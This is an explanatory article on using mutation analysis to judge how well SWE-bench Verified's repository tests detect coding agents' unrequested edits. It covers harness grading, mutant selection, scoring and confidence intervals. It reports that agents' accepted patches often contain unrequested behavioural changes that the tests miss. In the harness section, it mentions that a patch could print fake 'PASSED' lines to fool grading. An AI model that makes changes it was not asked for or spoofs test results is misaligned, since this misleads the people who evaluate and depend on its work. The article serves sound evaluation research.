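# Mutation analysis of the repository tests that grade coding agents

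## How repository tests grade a patch, and what mutation testing measures

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by reading files, editing them and running commands. Benchmarks commonly grade the agent's patch, the set of changes it made to the code, by running a fixed set of tests and accepting the patch if they all pass. A test is a short piece of code, usually written by the repository's developers, that calls part of the program and compares the result with an expected value. Mutation testing, or mutation analysis, is a much older technique for grading the tests themselves. It makes small deliberate changes to a program, one at a time, and counts how many cause at least one test to fail.

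Agents often change more than the task called for, and a benchmark that only runs tests can reject those extra changes only if they make a test fail. This limitation hardly mattered in 2023, because models solved almost no tasks. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported that the best model resolved 1.96% of their new benchmark. The limitation matters much more now that most patches pass. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) evaluated eighteen recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the benchmark, and those models resolved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks they attempted.

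### From pull request to benchmark task

SWE-bench turns the history of open-source projects into tasks. Its raw material is the pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes and that a project's maintainers may merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 of them from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub) and that edited test files. Each of these pull requests supplies four things:

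- the issue text, with comments only up to the pull request's first commit, so that no details of the solution leak in;
- the base commit, which is the snapshot of the repository that the developer started from;
- the test patch, which holds the developer's changes to files whose paths contain a word like "test" or "testing";
- the reference patch, also called the gold patch, which holds everything else the developer changed and so contains the fix.

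An agent gets the issue text and the repository at the base commit. It does not get either patch.

Jimenez and colleagues identified the tests relevant to the fix by running the tests twice, once with only the test patch applied and once with the reference patch added. A fail-to-pass test fails on the first run and passes on the second, and it checks that the agent made the requested change. A pass-to-pass test passes on both runs and checks that existing behaviour still works. A task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests are together called its task tests. The benchmark ignores any test that fails with the reference patch applied, even if it passed before, so it treats the developer's fix as correct even where the fix broke something.

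Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests called functions that the reference patch introduced, because an agent would have to guess the names. The benchmark includes 2,294 of the 11,407 candidates.

The test command runs only the test files that the test patch edits. It lists those files by path and runs every test in them, old and new. The pass-to-pass tests are therefore whichever other tests those files happen to contain. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, for a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. Tasks from the web framework Flask average 32.5 pass-to-pass tests, while matplotlib tasks average 242.4. These counts don't measure how much code the tests reach, since a test in one file can call functions throughout the repository.

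### How the harness reaches a verdict

The harness is the program that grades patches. According to SWE-bench's *Harness API* documentation and the source code it reproduces, the current version starts a container, an isolated environment that already holds the repository, and then works through these steps:

1. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch will not apply, grading stops there and the task does not count as resolved.
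2. It runs an evaluation script. The script puts the test files into the state the developer's test patch prescribes and runs the tests.
3. It reads the log and assigns each test a status, such as passed, failed or skipped.
4. It compares those statuses with the task's two lists. Every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test has to succeed, or the task stays unresolved.

The 2023 paper describes a different order, in which the developer's test patch is applied first and the agent's patch second. Goel and colleagues point out that SWE-bench grading resets test files, so an agent's edits to tests do not affect the result. Such edits are common, appearing in 81.5% of the accepted patches they studied on SWE-bench Verified.

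In applying the all-or-nothing rule, the harness counts the old behaviour as maintained if a pass-to-pass test is reported as skipped, but it counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as a failure. The harness's developers note in the source code that a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines into the log, for instance from a test configuration file. As a cross-check, the harness discards a run if the test command exited with an error but the log shows no failing test. No person or other model reads the patch during grading.

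### Edits that nobody asked for

An unrequested edit is a change in an agent's patch that is neither part of the task nor needed to complete it. A helper function that the fix needs is not an unrequested edit, even if the issue never mentions it.

Goel and colleagues give a made-up example in which a user reports that `parse_date("")` raises an error instead of returning `None`. The task's test asserts that the call returns `None`. The developer's fix adds two lines. The agent's patch contains a fix, but also adds a check on the argument's type, renames a local variable and adds a debug log line. Removing the fix makes the test fail, but removing any one of the other three changes does not.

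The renamed variable does not change behaviour. For every input, the function returns the same value or raises the same error as before. The type check may well change behaviour. Suppose it returns `None` for anything that is not a string, where the old code raised a `TypeError`. A caller that passes a number by mistake used to crash on the spot, and now it carries an empty date onward, perhaps into a database. (The log line falls somewhere in between, depending on whether one counts log output as behaviour.)

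A reader learns nothing about either edit from a passing result. The rename can't make an ordinary test fail, and the type check can do so only if a test calls `parse_date` with something other than a string and checks the result. The fail-to-pass test uses an empty string, so unless one of the pass-to-pass tests uses a number or a list, the benchmark gives the same verdict with or without the type check.

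Edits that change behaviour in this way are common in accepted patches. Goel and colleagues took patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, removed each block of changed code one at a time and reran the task tests. Where the tests still passed, they had a language model write behavioural probes, which are scripts that call the changed code and compare its outputs between versions of the program. They probed 3,559 such blocks. For 1,586 of them (44.6%), the agent's patch matched the behaviour of the developer's version only after the block was removed, and the researchers classed these as unrequested behavioural changes. This treats the developer's fix as the measure of what the task required, which is reasonable but imperfect because an issue can allow more than one behaviour.

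The 44.6% is based only on blocks from patches that passed the task tests, so it does not measure how often tests miss unrequested edits. If an unrequested edit had broken a task test, the patch would have failed and been left out of the sample. Measuring how well the tests catch these edits would require the detection rate, which is the share of all unrequested edits that make at least one task test fail. This rate cannot be calculated from accepted patches, because the only unrequested edits they contain are ones the tests missed.

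### Planting changes and counting the failures

Mutation testing avoids that problem because the researcher plants the changes and so knows how many there were. The technique dates from the 1970s. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) presented it to working programmers. *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data* (1980), Budd's doctoral thesis at Yale, credits his adviser Richard Lipton with the original idea.

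The procedure starts from a program on which the tests pass. For a benchmark task, that means the repository with a working patch already in place, because the fail-to-pass tests fail without one. A tool then makes a copy of the program with one small change in it, and this copy is a mutant. Typical changes replace `>` with `>=` or `+` with `*`, force a condition to be true, alter a constant or delete a statement. The tool runs the tests on the mutant. If a test that passed on the original program now fails, that test kills the mutant. If all of them still pass, the mutant survives. The tool does this for many mutants, and the result is a single fraction:

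mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all valid mutants

Valid mutants are, roughly, the ones that the tool managed to build and test properly.

Suppose the developer's two lines in the date parser are `if text == "":` followed by `return None`. The table shows the results of running three tests on each of four mutants of those lines. The first test is the fail-to-pass test from the example. The other two each parse a real date, such as 1 March 2024, and would pass before and after the fix, so they could be pass-to-pass tests.

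| Mutant | Empty string, checks for `None` | Real date, ignores the result | Real date, checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `==` becomes `!=` | fails | passes | fails |
| `None` becomes `""` | fails | passes | passes |
| the condition becomes `True` | passes | passes | fails |
| `==` becomes `<=` | passes | passes | passes |

The fail-to-pass test alone kills two of the four mutants, a score of 50%. It misses the third even though that mutant makes `parse_date` return `None` for every input. Killing it requires a test of the old behaviour, which raises the score to 75%. The fourth mutant survives because the empty string is the only string less than or equal to the empty string, so on strings the mutant and the original always agree. An equivalent mutant is one that no input can distinguish from the original, and an adjusted mutation score excludes such mutants.

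The test that ignores its result is the odd one in the table, and it shows the difference between running a line and checking what the line did. That test executes the mutated condition every time. A coverage report, which lists the lines that a set of tests executes, would mark the condition as covered. Yet the test kills nothing. A kill needs three things to happen:

- the test reaches the mutated code;
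- the mutation puts the program into a different state from the original, which depends on the input;
- the difference travels to an output, and the test checks that output.

Coverage shows only that the first condition is met. The same three conditions determine whether a test fails on an agent's type check or any other edit, which is the main reason to think mutation scores might be relevant to unrequested edits.

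The founders of mutation testing gave two reasons for using small changes, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, to stand in for the mistakes programmers really make. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assumed that a competent programmer who understands the task but fails to write a correct program still writes one that is close to correct, so small changes are a sensible place to look for faults. DeMillo and colleagues also described what they called the coupling effect: in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones.

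### From planted changes to unrequested ones

Suppose a benchmark's task tests kill 75 of every 100 mutants, which are changes planted on purpose. The tests' mutation score, *M*, is then 75%. Let *D* be the detection rate, the share of unrequested edits in agents' patches that the same tests catch. Does *M* alone justify the claim that *D* ≤ *M*, which here would mean that the tests catch at most 75% of those edits?

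The two founding assumptions do not settle it. Both are about errors, and an unrequested edit need not be an error. The type check, for example, might be an improvement that nobody wanted in this patch. The coupling effect is also a reason to expect more detection, since it implies that tests that catch simple faults will catch complicated ones too. A ceiling on *D* requires inferring that tests that miss mutants would also miss agents' edits. That inference depends on how the edits compare with mutants, both in what they change and in where in the repository they fall.

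## Setting up the measurement on a benchmark task

Before running any tests, the researcher chooses which version of the program to mutate, which part of its code to mutate, and which kinds of mutation to allow. These choices can raise or lower the mutation score even if the tests stay the same. They also determine whether the score is relevant to unrequested edits.

A short function is enough to work through the whole procedure. Suppose a web application shows search results in pages, and `page_slice` calculates where a page starts and ends in the full list:

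```python
def page_slice(page, size, total):
    if size <= 0:
        raise ValueError
    start = (page - 1) * size
    end = start + size
    if end > total:
        end = total
    return (start, end)
```

Users had complained that the last page ran past the end of the list, so the developer added the two lines that lower `end` to `total`. The fail-to-pass test checks that the code returns `(20, 25)` for page 3 of 25 results, with ten to a page. Without the fix, the code returns `(20, 30)`. The pass-to-pass test checks that the code returns `(0, 10)` for page 1, which it does with or without the fix.

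### Choosing the version to mutate

There are three candidates, and each one answers a different question.

| Version | Tests that can kill a mutant | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | pass-to-pass only | how well the selected existing tests protect the old code |
| Base commit plus reference patch | both kinds | how closely the benchmark checks the developer's solution |
| Base commit plus an agent's patch | both kinds, if the patch passed | how closely the benchmark checks the code this agent wrote |

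Fail-to-pass tests can't kill mutants of the base commit because they already fail there. Mutating the program after applying the reference patch gives each task one score that does not depend on any agent, so this is the natural choice for a claim about a benchmark. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Probe to Generate* to look for gaps in the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

Goel and colleagues mutated agents' patches instead, because they wanted to know whether agents write good tests. Such a score depends on the agents as well as the tests. It is also awkward for studying unrequested edits, because the patch may already contain some that the task tests missed. Mutating such an edit shows only whether the tests would detect a further change to it.

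### Choosing the region and the operators

The region is the part of the code that the tool may mutate. Goel and colleagues restricted mutants to the lines the agent had changed. Li and colleagues allowed them anywhere in a function that the reference patch touches. For code outside any function, they allowed mutants only on the lines the patch changes.

For the developer's fix to `page_slice`, a changed-lines rule allows mutants only on the two lines the fix changed, which shows whether the tests check the fix. A whole-function rule also allows mutants in the check on `size` and the calculation of `start`, which the fix didn't touch, so it also shows whether the tests check the surrounding code. Neither rule covers the rest of the repository, where an agent may also have made edits.

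A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change. Li and colleagues used 32 operators, which they adapted from the Python tools mutmut, MutPy and Cosmic Ray. Some swap `break` with `continue`, and others return `None` in place of a value, shift the end of a slice or silence an exception. (They also had a language model write mutants, which is a different method with different problems.)

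Choosing the mutation operators means deciding which kinds of change the tests should detect, and the mix of operators affects the score. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the task tests killed 66% of the mutants that changed a constant and 89% of those that changed a condition. A tool that makes a larger share of its changes to constants will therefore report a lower score for the same tests.

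### Running the tests

Once the researcher has made these choices, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the task tests on the unmutated program and record which ones pass. This is the control run.
2. Apply one mutation and check that the program still loads.
3. Run every task test that passed in the control run, without stopping at the first failure.
4. Record the result of each test on this mutant.
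5. Undo the mutation and go on to the next one.

If the test command fails on the unmutated code, every mutant counts as killed and the score is meaningless, according to *Mutation Testing*, a documentation page from Protea, a Python project that uses Cosmic Ray. In a benchmark task, it is more likely that only some tests fail, such as one out of fifty because the researcher's machine has no network access. Goel and colleagues ignored any test that had failed in the control run. They also checked that the files on disk matched the agent's final patch exactly.

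Some mutants raise an error when Python imports the mutated module, so every test that imports it fails, whatever the test checks. Counting these mutants as killed would inflate the score, and Goel and colleagues excluded them. A mutant that crashes in the middle of a test does count as killed, because the program loaded and the test reached the mutated code, which failed visibly.

Timeouts are harder to classify. A mutation can make a loop run forever, so the tool has to give up at some point. Suppose the tests kill 70 of 100 mutants, miss 25 and time out on the remaining 5. The score is 75% if timeouts count as kills, 73.7% if the researcher leaves them out and 70% if they count as survivors. Li and colleagues discarded runs that timed out. In a separate part of their study, Goel and colleagues removed blocks from agents' patches and recorded a run that hung repeatedly as a failure. Counting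 a repeatable hang as a kill seems closer to how a benchmark would treat a patch that never finishes its tests, but the researcher should first rerun the mutant to rule out a slow machine. A published score should come with the timeout rule and the number of timeouts so that readers can recalculate it.

Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code. If one fails on a mutant that should survive, the mutant looks killed. The risk grows with the number of tests. If each of the median task's 51 pass-to-pass tests failed at random once in 1,000 runs, about 5% of the mutants that should survive would look killed.

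Repeating the control run helps catch flaky tests, but only those that fail often. For a different experiment, Goel and colleagues accepted an agent's test command only if it passed twice in a row with the same number of passing tests. A test that fails once in 100 runs would pass that check 98% of the time. A better safeguard is to rerun the failing test on both the mutant and the unmutated program before counting a kill.

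### Six mutants of `page_slice`

The table shows what each of six mutants of the reference-patched function returns in the two tests. The fail-to-pass test expects `(20, 25)` and the pass-to-pass test expects `(0, 10)`.

| Mutant | Fail-to-pass test gets | Pass-to-pass test gets | Tests that kill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `size <= 0` becomes `size < 0` | (20, 25) | (0, 10) | neither |
| `page - 1` becomes `page + 1` | (40, 25) | (20, 25) | both |
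| `*` becomes `/` | (0.2, 10.2) | (0.0, 10.0) | fail-to-pass |
| `end > total` becomes `end >= total` | (20, 25) | (0, 10) | neither |
| `end = total` becomes `end = None` | (20, None) | (0, 10) | fail-to-pass |
| `end > total` becomes `end < total` | (20, 30) | (0, 25) | both |

The first mutant survives because neither test uses a page size of zero, for which the original function raises an error and the mutant returns `(0, 0)`. The division mutant passes the pass-to-pass test because Python treats 0.0 and 0 as equal, although it would return `(0.1, 10.1)` for page 2. The `>=` mutant is equivalent to the original because the two could differ only when `end` equals `total`, and the mutant then sets `end` to the value it already has.

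The two tests together kill four of the six mutants, a score of 67%. The pass-to-pass test alone kills two, or 33%. Without the equivalent mutant, the scores are 4/5 (80%) and 2/5 (40%).

In this example, the fail-to-pass test kills the same four mutants on its own, so the pass-to-pass test adds nothing to the combined score. A researcher can find this out only by recording every test's result on every mutant. If the tool had run the fail-to-pass test first and stopped testing each mutant after its first failure, it would have recorded no kills for the pass-to-pass test.

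The choice of region also affects the score here. Three of the mutants are on the two lines of the fix. One of the three is the equivalent mutant, and the tests kill the other two. Counting only mutants on the changed lines would therefore give an adjusted score of 100%, compared with 80% for the whole function.

### Which mutants bear on unrequested edits

A mutant is relevant to unrequested edits if it changes behaviour that should have stayed the same. An input reveals such a mutant if the base commit and the reference-patched program give the same result on it but the mutant gives a different one.

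No such input exists for the mutant that sets `end` to `None`. This mutant differs from the developer's version only when `end` exceeds `total`, which is the case where the issue asked for new behaviour. Killing it shows that the tests check the fix, but not whether they would catch an extra edit elsewhere in the function.

The `end < total` mutant changes the result for page 1, which should have stayed the same, but it also brings back the original bug. An agent that submitted it would have gotten the fix wrong rather than added something to it, so it makes sense to leave this mutant out too.

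The three remaining mutants change the `size` check, the subtraction and the multiplication, all on lines that the developer did not touch. The task tests kill two of them (67%), and the pass-to-pass test alone kills one (33%). The 80% for the whole function overstated how well the tests catch unrequested edits, because it included kills that only showed the fix was working.

The fail-to-pass test has to run the old calculation of `start` to reach the new behaviour, so it kills the division mutant that the pass-to-pass test misses. Using only the pass-to-pass score would therefore understate what the benchmark can detect.

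Sorting thousands of mutants by hand in this way would take too long. A faster method is to keep only the mutants on lines that the reference patch left unchanged. This will misclassify some mutants, since an old line may run only in the situation that the fix addresses, and a mutant on a new line may affect old behaviour, as the `end < total` mutant does. A more careful method would run behavioural probes on the base commit, the reference-patched program and the mutant, and compare the outputs.

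### Why a score does not carry over to another version

A score measured on one version may not apply to the others. Most earlier studies had relied on a related assumption, that a set of tests will get similar coverage on a faulty program and on its fixed version. Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) called this the Clean Program Assumption and questioned it in *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*.

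They tested the assumption on real faults in four sets of C programs, including Grep and Make. For each fault, they ran thousands of randomly chosen test sets on the faulty and fixed versions and compared the results. Mutation scores differed significantly in 86% of cases, more often than statement coverage did (60%). With that many test sets, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the 86% probably overstates the practical problem. But some of the differences were large, and they went in both directions, which rules out a standard correction.

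The base commit and the reference-patched program in a SWE-bench task are a faulty and fixed pair of this kind. For `page_slice`, only the first three mutants in the table can be created on the base commit, because the other three change lines that the fix added. The pass-to-pass test kills one of the three mutants on the base commit (33%) and two of the five non-equivalent mutants on the patched program (40%).

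Two correct versions of the program can also get different mutation scores. An agent might write the fix as `end = min(start + size, total)`, which does the same thing but contains no comparison to mutate, so the tool would generate a different set of mutants. A score from the reference-patched program is therefore only a proxy when the question is about edits in agents' patches, and researchers should state which version they mutated when they publish a score.

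### Cost and sampling

In 2016 slides about Cosmic Ray, Austin Bingham described mutation testing as a nested loop over the operators and the places in the code where each one applies, with a test run for every mutant. The cost follows from that:

machine time ≈ number of mutants × time to run the task tests once

The control runs add a little to the total. Goel and colleagues listed 96,790 possible mutants in the code of 6,728 agent patches. If we assume one minute per test run for illustration, testing them all would take 67 days on one machine. They scored 1,962 mutants in an experiment on 271 tasks.

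Running several mutants at once and skipping tests that never reach the mutated line both save time without changing the result. Stopping at the first failure saves more time, but the researcher loses the separate fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass scores.

The other way to save time is to sample. The simplest method is to list all the mutants in the region and draw some at random, which gives an unbiased estimate of the full list's score. If the true score on a task is 75%, the score from a random sample of 100 mutants from a much longer list will usually be within about 8.5 percentage points of it.

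Li and colleagues instead made ten attempts for each operator, each at a randomly chosen place where the operator applied, and then removed duplicates. This always includes the single mutant of an operator that fits only one place, but only about nine (22%) of the mutants of an operator that fits 40. The method suits their aim of finding a variety of gaps in the tests. But the share of these mutants that the tests kill would not estimate the share for all possible mutants unless the researcher gave more weight to the operators with many places.

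### Confidence intervals when mutants share a task

Mutants of the same task tend to have the same outcome because the same tests run against all of them. A test that calls a function and checks the result carefully may kill nearly every mutant in that function, while all of them survive if no test calls it. Ten mutants from one task therefore carry less information than ten mutants from ten tasks, and a confidence interval computed as if mutants were independent will be too narrow.

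The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks:

1. From a study of, say, 271 tasks, draw 271 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the mutants of each drawn task together and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Goel and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling tasks in this way. The interval for the task tests' score is 6.9 percentage points wide. The standard formula for independent observations would give about 3.7 points, so their 1,962 mutants gave about as precise an estimate as roughly 570 independent ones would.

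This affects how a researcher should spend a fixed budget. If every task contributes *m* mutants, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two mutants from the same task, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

A *ρ* of about 0.4 would roughly fit Goel and colleagues' interval. With that value, a true score of 75% and a budget of 1,000 mutants, testing ten mutants from each of 100 tasks gives a margin of error of about 5.8 percentage points. Testing two from each of 500 tasks reduces it to about 3.2 points with the same number of test runs. Covering more tasks is usually better, unless setting up each task's container takes a lot of time or computing resources.

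Even the clustered interval may be somewhat too narrow, because tasks from the same repository share developers and testing habits. It also doesn't account for the choice of version, region or operators.

The researcher also has to decide how to combine the tasks. Suppose the tests kill 90 of 100 mutants in one task and 2 of 10 in another. Pooling the mutants gives 92/110, or 84%, and gives more weight to tasks with more mutants. Averaging the two task scores gives 55% and weights the tasks equally. SWE-bench also counts each task once, so the average arguably suits a claim about the benchmark better, but a task's score is very noisy if it is based on only one or two mutants.

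### mutmut and Cosmic Ray

mutmut is a mutation testing tool for Python that aims to be easy to use. It works out which tests to run for each mutant, runs in parallel and remembers finished work. The Python developer Ned Batchelder tried version 1.3.1 in 2019. That version began with a full run of the tests, which served as the control and also set the time limit: a mutant timed out if the tests took ten times as long as they had in the first run. It reported timeouts separately from killed and surviving mutants.

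The current version does not mutate code outside functions, so a task whose fix changes only a module-level constant or lookup table yields no mutants and drops out of the results. Version 2 can mutate such code. By default, the current version also skips most functions that have a decorator, a line starting with `@` that modifies the function below it. Goel and colleagues had to adapt the tool to mutate the bodies of those functions.

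Cosmic Ray splits the work into separate commands. The `init` command lists all the mutations and creates a database with one record for each. The `baseline` command does the control run, and `exec` works through the list and stores each result. According to Cosmic Ray's *Tutorial*, the database tracks progress so that the user can stop a long run and resume it later. If a test run exceeds the time limit, Cosmic Ray stops it and labels the mutant "incompetent", a category the researcher must count or exclude under the stated rule.

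The listing step takes about 15 to 30 seconds per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a typical SWE-bench repository of 400,000 lines would take 1.7 to 3.3 hours before the first test ran, so restricting the tool to the files in the patch region saves time. Cosmic Ray's *Command Line Interface* also lists filters that narrow the set of mutations, including one based on Git changes. It lists a command that spreads the work across several workers, each with its own copy of the repository.

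Both tools normally report one overall result per mutant, which does not show whether fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass tests killed it. The researcher can run the tool twice, once with each list of tests, or have the test command log every test's result and build the table of kills from those logs.

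## Mutation scores measured on SWE-bench Verified

Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 mutants in code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the task tests killed 77.1% of them. The tests killed 83.4% of the mutants in code required for the tests to pass, but only 31.2% of those in code that was not required. How much the lower figure shows about unrequested edits depends on how the researchers decided which code was required.

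### Sorting a patch into needed and unneeded units

The method removes one piece of the patch at a time and watches the tests:

1. Compare the original and final version of each file and group the changed lines into units. A unit is a run of changed lines in one file. Two runs with a single unchanged line between them count as one unit, and so does a whole new or deleted file.
2. Set aside the units that are not code, such as tests, documentation, configuration and comments.
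3. For each code unit, restore the original lines, leave the rest of the patch in place and run the task tests.
4. If the tests fail, label the unit needed. If they still pass, label it unneeded.

In the date-parser example, only the fix is needed.

A patch with only one code unit can't contain unneeded code under this method, because removing the unit removes the fix. This applies to 3,781 of 6,724 patches (56%). If the agent had written the type check directly above the fix, the two would have formed one unit, and the type check would have counted as needed. The method can also label needed code as unneeded. If an agent strips stray spaces from a date in two separate places, and the tests pass when either one is removed but fail when both are, the method labels both units unneeded.

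On average, 11% of the code units in a patch are unneeded, but the share is about 26% when the units from all patches are pooled (3,987 of roughly 15,200). The per-patch average is lower because more than half of the patches automatically score zero.

Code that the method classes as unneeded may still be wanted. When Goel and colleagues applied the same method to the developers' patches, 434 of 1,317 code units (33%) came out as unneeded. Developers presumably had reasons for most of that code, but the task tests don't check it. This is also true of some of the agents' code, since about a third of the unneeded units that the researchers probed brought the program's behaviour into line with the developer's fix.

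### Which tasks and mutants made it into the experiment

The experiment also had to score the agents' own tests, so it used only tasks with a patch that edited both Python source files and test files. This left 387 tasks from 11 repositories. GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its accepted patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 45 of 367, so the experiment could use far more code from some models than from others.

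Each task then had to pass four checks:

- the files on disk matched the agent's final patch;
- the task tests passed on the unmutated patch;
- the test runner found at least one of the agent's tests;
- at least one mutant loaded and ran.

Only 271 tasks passed. Of the 116 excluded, 115 failed the first check, mostly because of environment differences in astropy, django and sphinx, and one had no usable mutant. Losing this 30% of the tasks matters more than losing a random 30% would, because the losses are concentrated in three projects with their own testing practices.

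The researchers planned 2,937 mutants and report losing 85 for reasons other than the excluded tasks, so about 890 presumably belonged to those tasks. If the task tests had killed 60% of these 890, the overall score would have been roughly 72%, and if they had killed 90%, it would have been roughly 81%. Both scores lie outside the published interval, which describes only the tasks that remained.

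The other losses are minor. The 85 included 56 mutants that crashed on loading, 21 that the researchers skipped to stay within budget, and only three that timed out, so the choice of timeout rule hardly affects this score.

SWE-bench Verified is a Python benchmark, so the scores may not carry over to languages whose compilers would reject some mutants before any test ran. All of the mutants are also on lines that an agent had changed, which are often close to the behaviour that the fail-to-pass tests were written to check. The tests might catch mutants in more distant functions at a quite different rate.

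### How many mutants each set of tests killed

Goel and colleagues ran four sets of tests. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole tasks.

| Tests | Mutants killed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older tests, from the original versions of the test files the agent edited | 45.6% | 41.1–50.1% |
| The tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 63.7–72.5% |
| Task tests | 77.1% | 73.6–80.5% |
| Task tests plus behavioural probes | 84.7% | 82.0–87.2% |

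The agents' tests did fairly well, considering that the agents never saw the task tests. Together, the old and new tests in the files that the agents edited killed 79.7% of the mutants, about the same as the task tests.

Tests that the agents added or strengthened killed 102 mutants that the task tests missed, or 5.2% of all mutants (interval 3.7–6.9%). The researchers did not count a kill if the older version of the same test also killed the mutant, but a different older test may have caught some of the 102. These mutants came from 46 of the 271 tasks. Adding the agents' tests to the benchmark would have raised the mutation score to at least 82.3%.

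The combined score of 84.7% includes results from probes, which were available for only 98 tasks. Those tasks accounted for 485 of the 2,937 planned mutants. The probes killed 239 mutants, including 148 that the task tests had missed, so probes on every task would probably have raised the score. But any changed return value or exception counts as a kill, even if no developer would object to the change. With a stricter choice of probes, the combined score was 79.4%, only 2.3 points above the score for the task tests alone.

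The task tests missed 449 mutants. The probes killed 148 of these, and the agents' tests killed another 81. So at least 229 of the 449, just over half, were not equivalent to the original code, and the task tests missed them because of gaps in the tests.

The score also varies by type of mutation:

| Mutation | Mutants | Killed by task tests | Killed by task tests plus probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant changed | 569 | 66.3% | 77.2% |
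| Return value changed | 143 | 78.3% | 84.6% |
| Statement deleted | 507 | 78.9% | 86.4% |
| Negation changed | 83 | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| `and`/`or` changed | 110 | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| Comparison changed | 195 | 81.5% | 89.7% |
| Arithmetic changed | 111 | 83.8% | 90.1% |
| Condition changed | 244 | 88.5% | 92.6% |

Changing a condition often sends the program down the wrong branch for many inputs, so tests can easily catch it. A changed constant may affect only the wording of an error message or a default that no test uses. Changes to constants make up 29% of the mutants, and leaving them out raises the task tests' mutation score from 77.1% to about 81.5%.

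The executed mutants differ in mix from the full list of 96,790 possible mutants that mutmut found in the agents' patches. The largest group in the full list (43.3%) changes the arguments of function calls, and the executed mutants have no separate category for these. About 20% of the listed mutants are in unneeded code, compared with 12% of the executed ones, and that difference alone would lower the overall score by about four points. The 77.1% score is therefore a fair summary of the 1,962 executed mutants, but not an estimate for the full list.

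The 77.1% of mutants that the tests killed is also easy to confuse with a figure from Li and colleagues, who mutated the code around the reference patches instead and found at least one surviving mutant in 77% of tasks. The two figures are compatible, because a task needs only one surviving mutant to be included in the 77%.

### Why the tests kill fewer mutants in unneeded code

The 83.4% score for needed code comes from 1,725 mutants, but the 31.2% score for unneeded code comes from only 237, of which the task tests killed 74. Goel and colleagues give no confidence interval for either score. If the 237 mutants were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 31.2% score would be about 25% to 37%. The real interval is wider because many of the mutants share a task. Still, sampling error can't plausibly explain the 52-point gap between the two scores.

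The labels explain at least part of it. The researchers called a unit unneeded because the task tests passed without it, and then they used those same tests to score mutants inside it. One might even expect the tests to kill nothing there. The type check from the date parser shows why some mutants die anyway:

```python
if not isinstance(text, str):
    return None
```

Suppose one of the task tests parses a real date and checks the result, but no test uses a non-string input.

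| Mutant | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the `return` becomes `pass` | the check has no effect | survives |
| the condition becomes `False` | the check has no effect | survives |
| `None` becomes `""` | changes the result for non-strings only | survives |
| the condition becomes `True` | returns `None` for every input | killed |
| `not` disappears | returns `None` for every string | killed |

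The first two mutants had to survive because they make the program behave as if the type check were not there, and the tests had already passed without it. The third survives because no test uses a non-string. The tests kill the last two because these mutants break the parsing of ordinary dates, so neither kill is evidence that any test covers the purpose of the type check.

*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in Java programs. Among 28,808 methods in 21 open-source projects, the study found 2,540 that the tests run but whose entire body can be deleted without making any test fail. The mutation score for these methods was on average 52 points lower than for other tested methods, but it was above zero in every project.

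The main reason was that mutants crashed the program. One of the methods threw an exception if it received fewer than two inputs, and every test gave it more than two. Deleting the method didn't affect the test results, but forcing its condition to be true made it throw the exception on every call, so the tests failed. In an extreme case, the tests for the HTML parser jsoup passed without one method's body but killed all 69 of the method's mutants, always because of a crash. Goel and colleagues don't report how their 74 mutants were killed. If crashes were also the main reason there, the 31.2% would overstate how well the tests check what unneeded code does.

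The labels also create a gap in a less obvious way. Removing a unit is itself a kind of mutation, only a large one, so the labels sort units by whether the tests caught one particular change to them. Imagine 1,000 units that the task really does require. The tests check half of them strictly and catch 90% of all changes there, including removals. They check the other half loosely and catch 20%. Removing each unit in turn would give:

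- 550 units labelled needed (450 strict and 100 loose), where the tests kill 77% of mutants;
- 450 units labelled unneeded (50 strict and 400 loose), where they kill 28%.

That is a gap of almost 50 points, even though the task required every unit. The 52-point gap in the real data therefore shows that the tests check some code much more strictly than other code, but it does not show that they check code less strictly because the task did not require it.

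The agents' own tests provide a partial check because they were not used in the labelling. They killed 73.2% of the mutants in needed code and 31.2% in unneeded code, a gap of 42 points. Some of this gap would probably remain under fairer labelling. But the agents and developers wrote tests for the same issues, so both sets are likely to be strict in the same places, and the 42-point gap is not an unbiased estimate either.

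A fairer comparison would label the code without running any tests. Goel and colleagues have such a label because they recorded which code units lie outside every function the developer's patch touched. The task tests needed about 38% of these 2,607 units. Kill rates for mutants inside and outside the functions the patch touched would avoid the circularity, but Goel and colleagues do not report them.

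The 31.2% comes only from accepted patches, so it measures how well the tests detect further damage to code that had already passed them. It is therefore the wrong number to use as a detection rate for unrequested edits.

### How much the pass-to-pass tests contribute

Goel and colleagues ran the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests together and reported only the combined mutation score. No published study seems to give separate scores for the two sets of tests on SWE-bench Verified.

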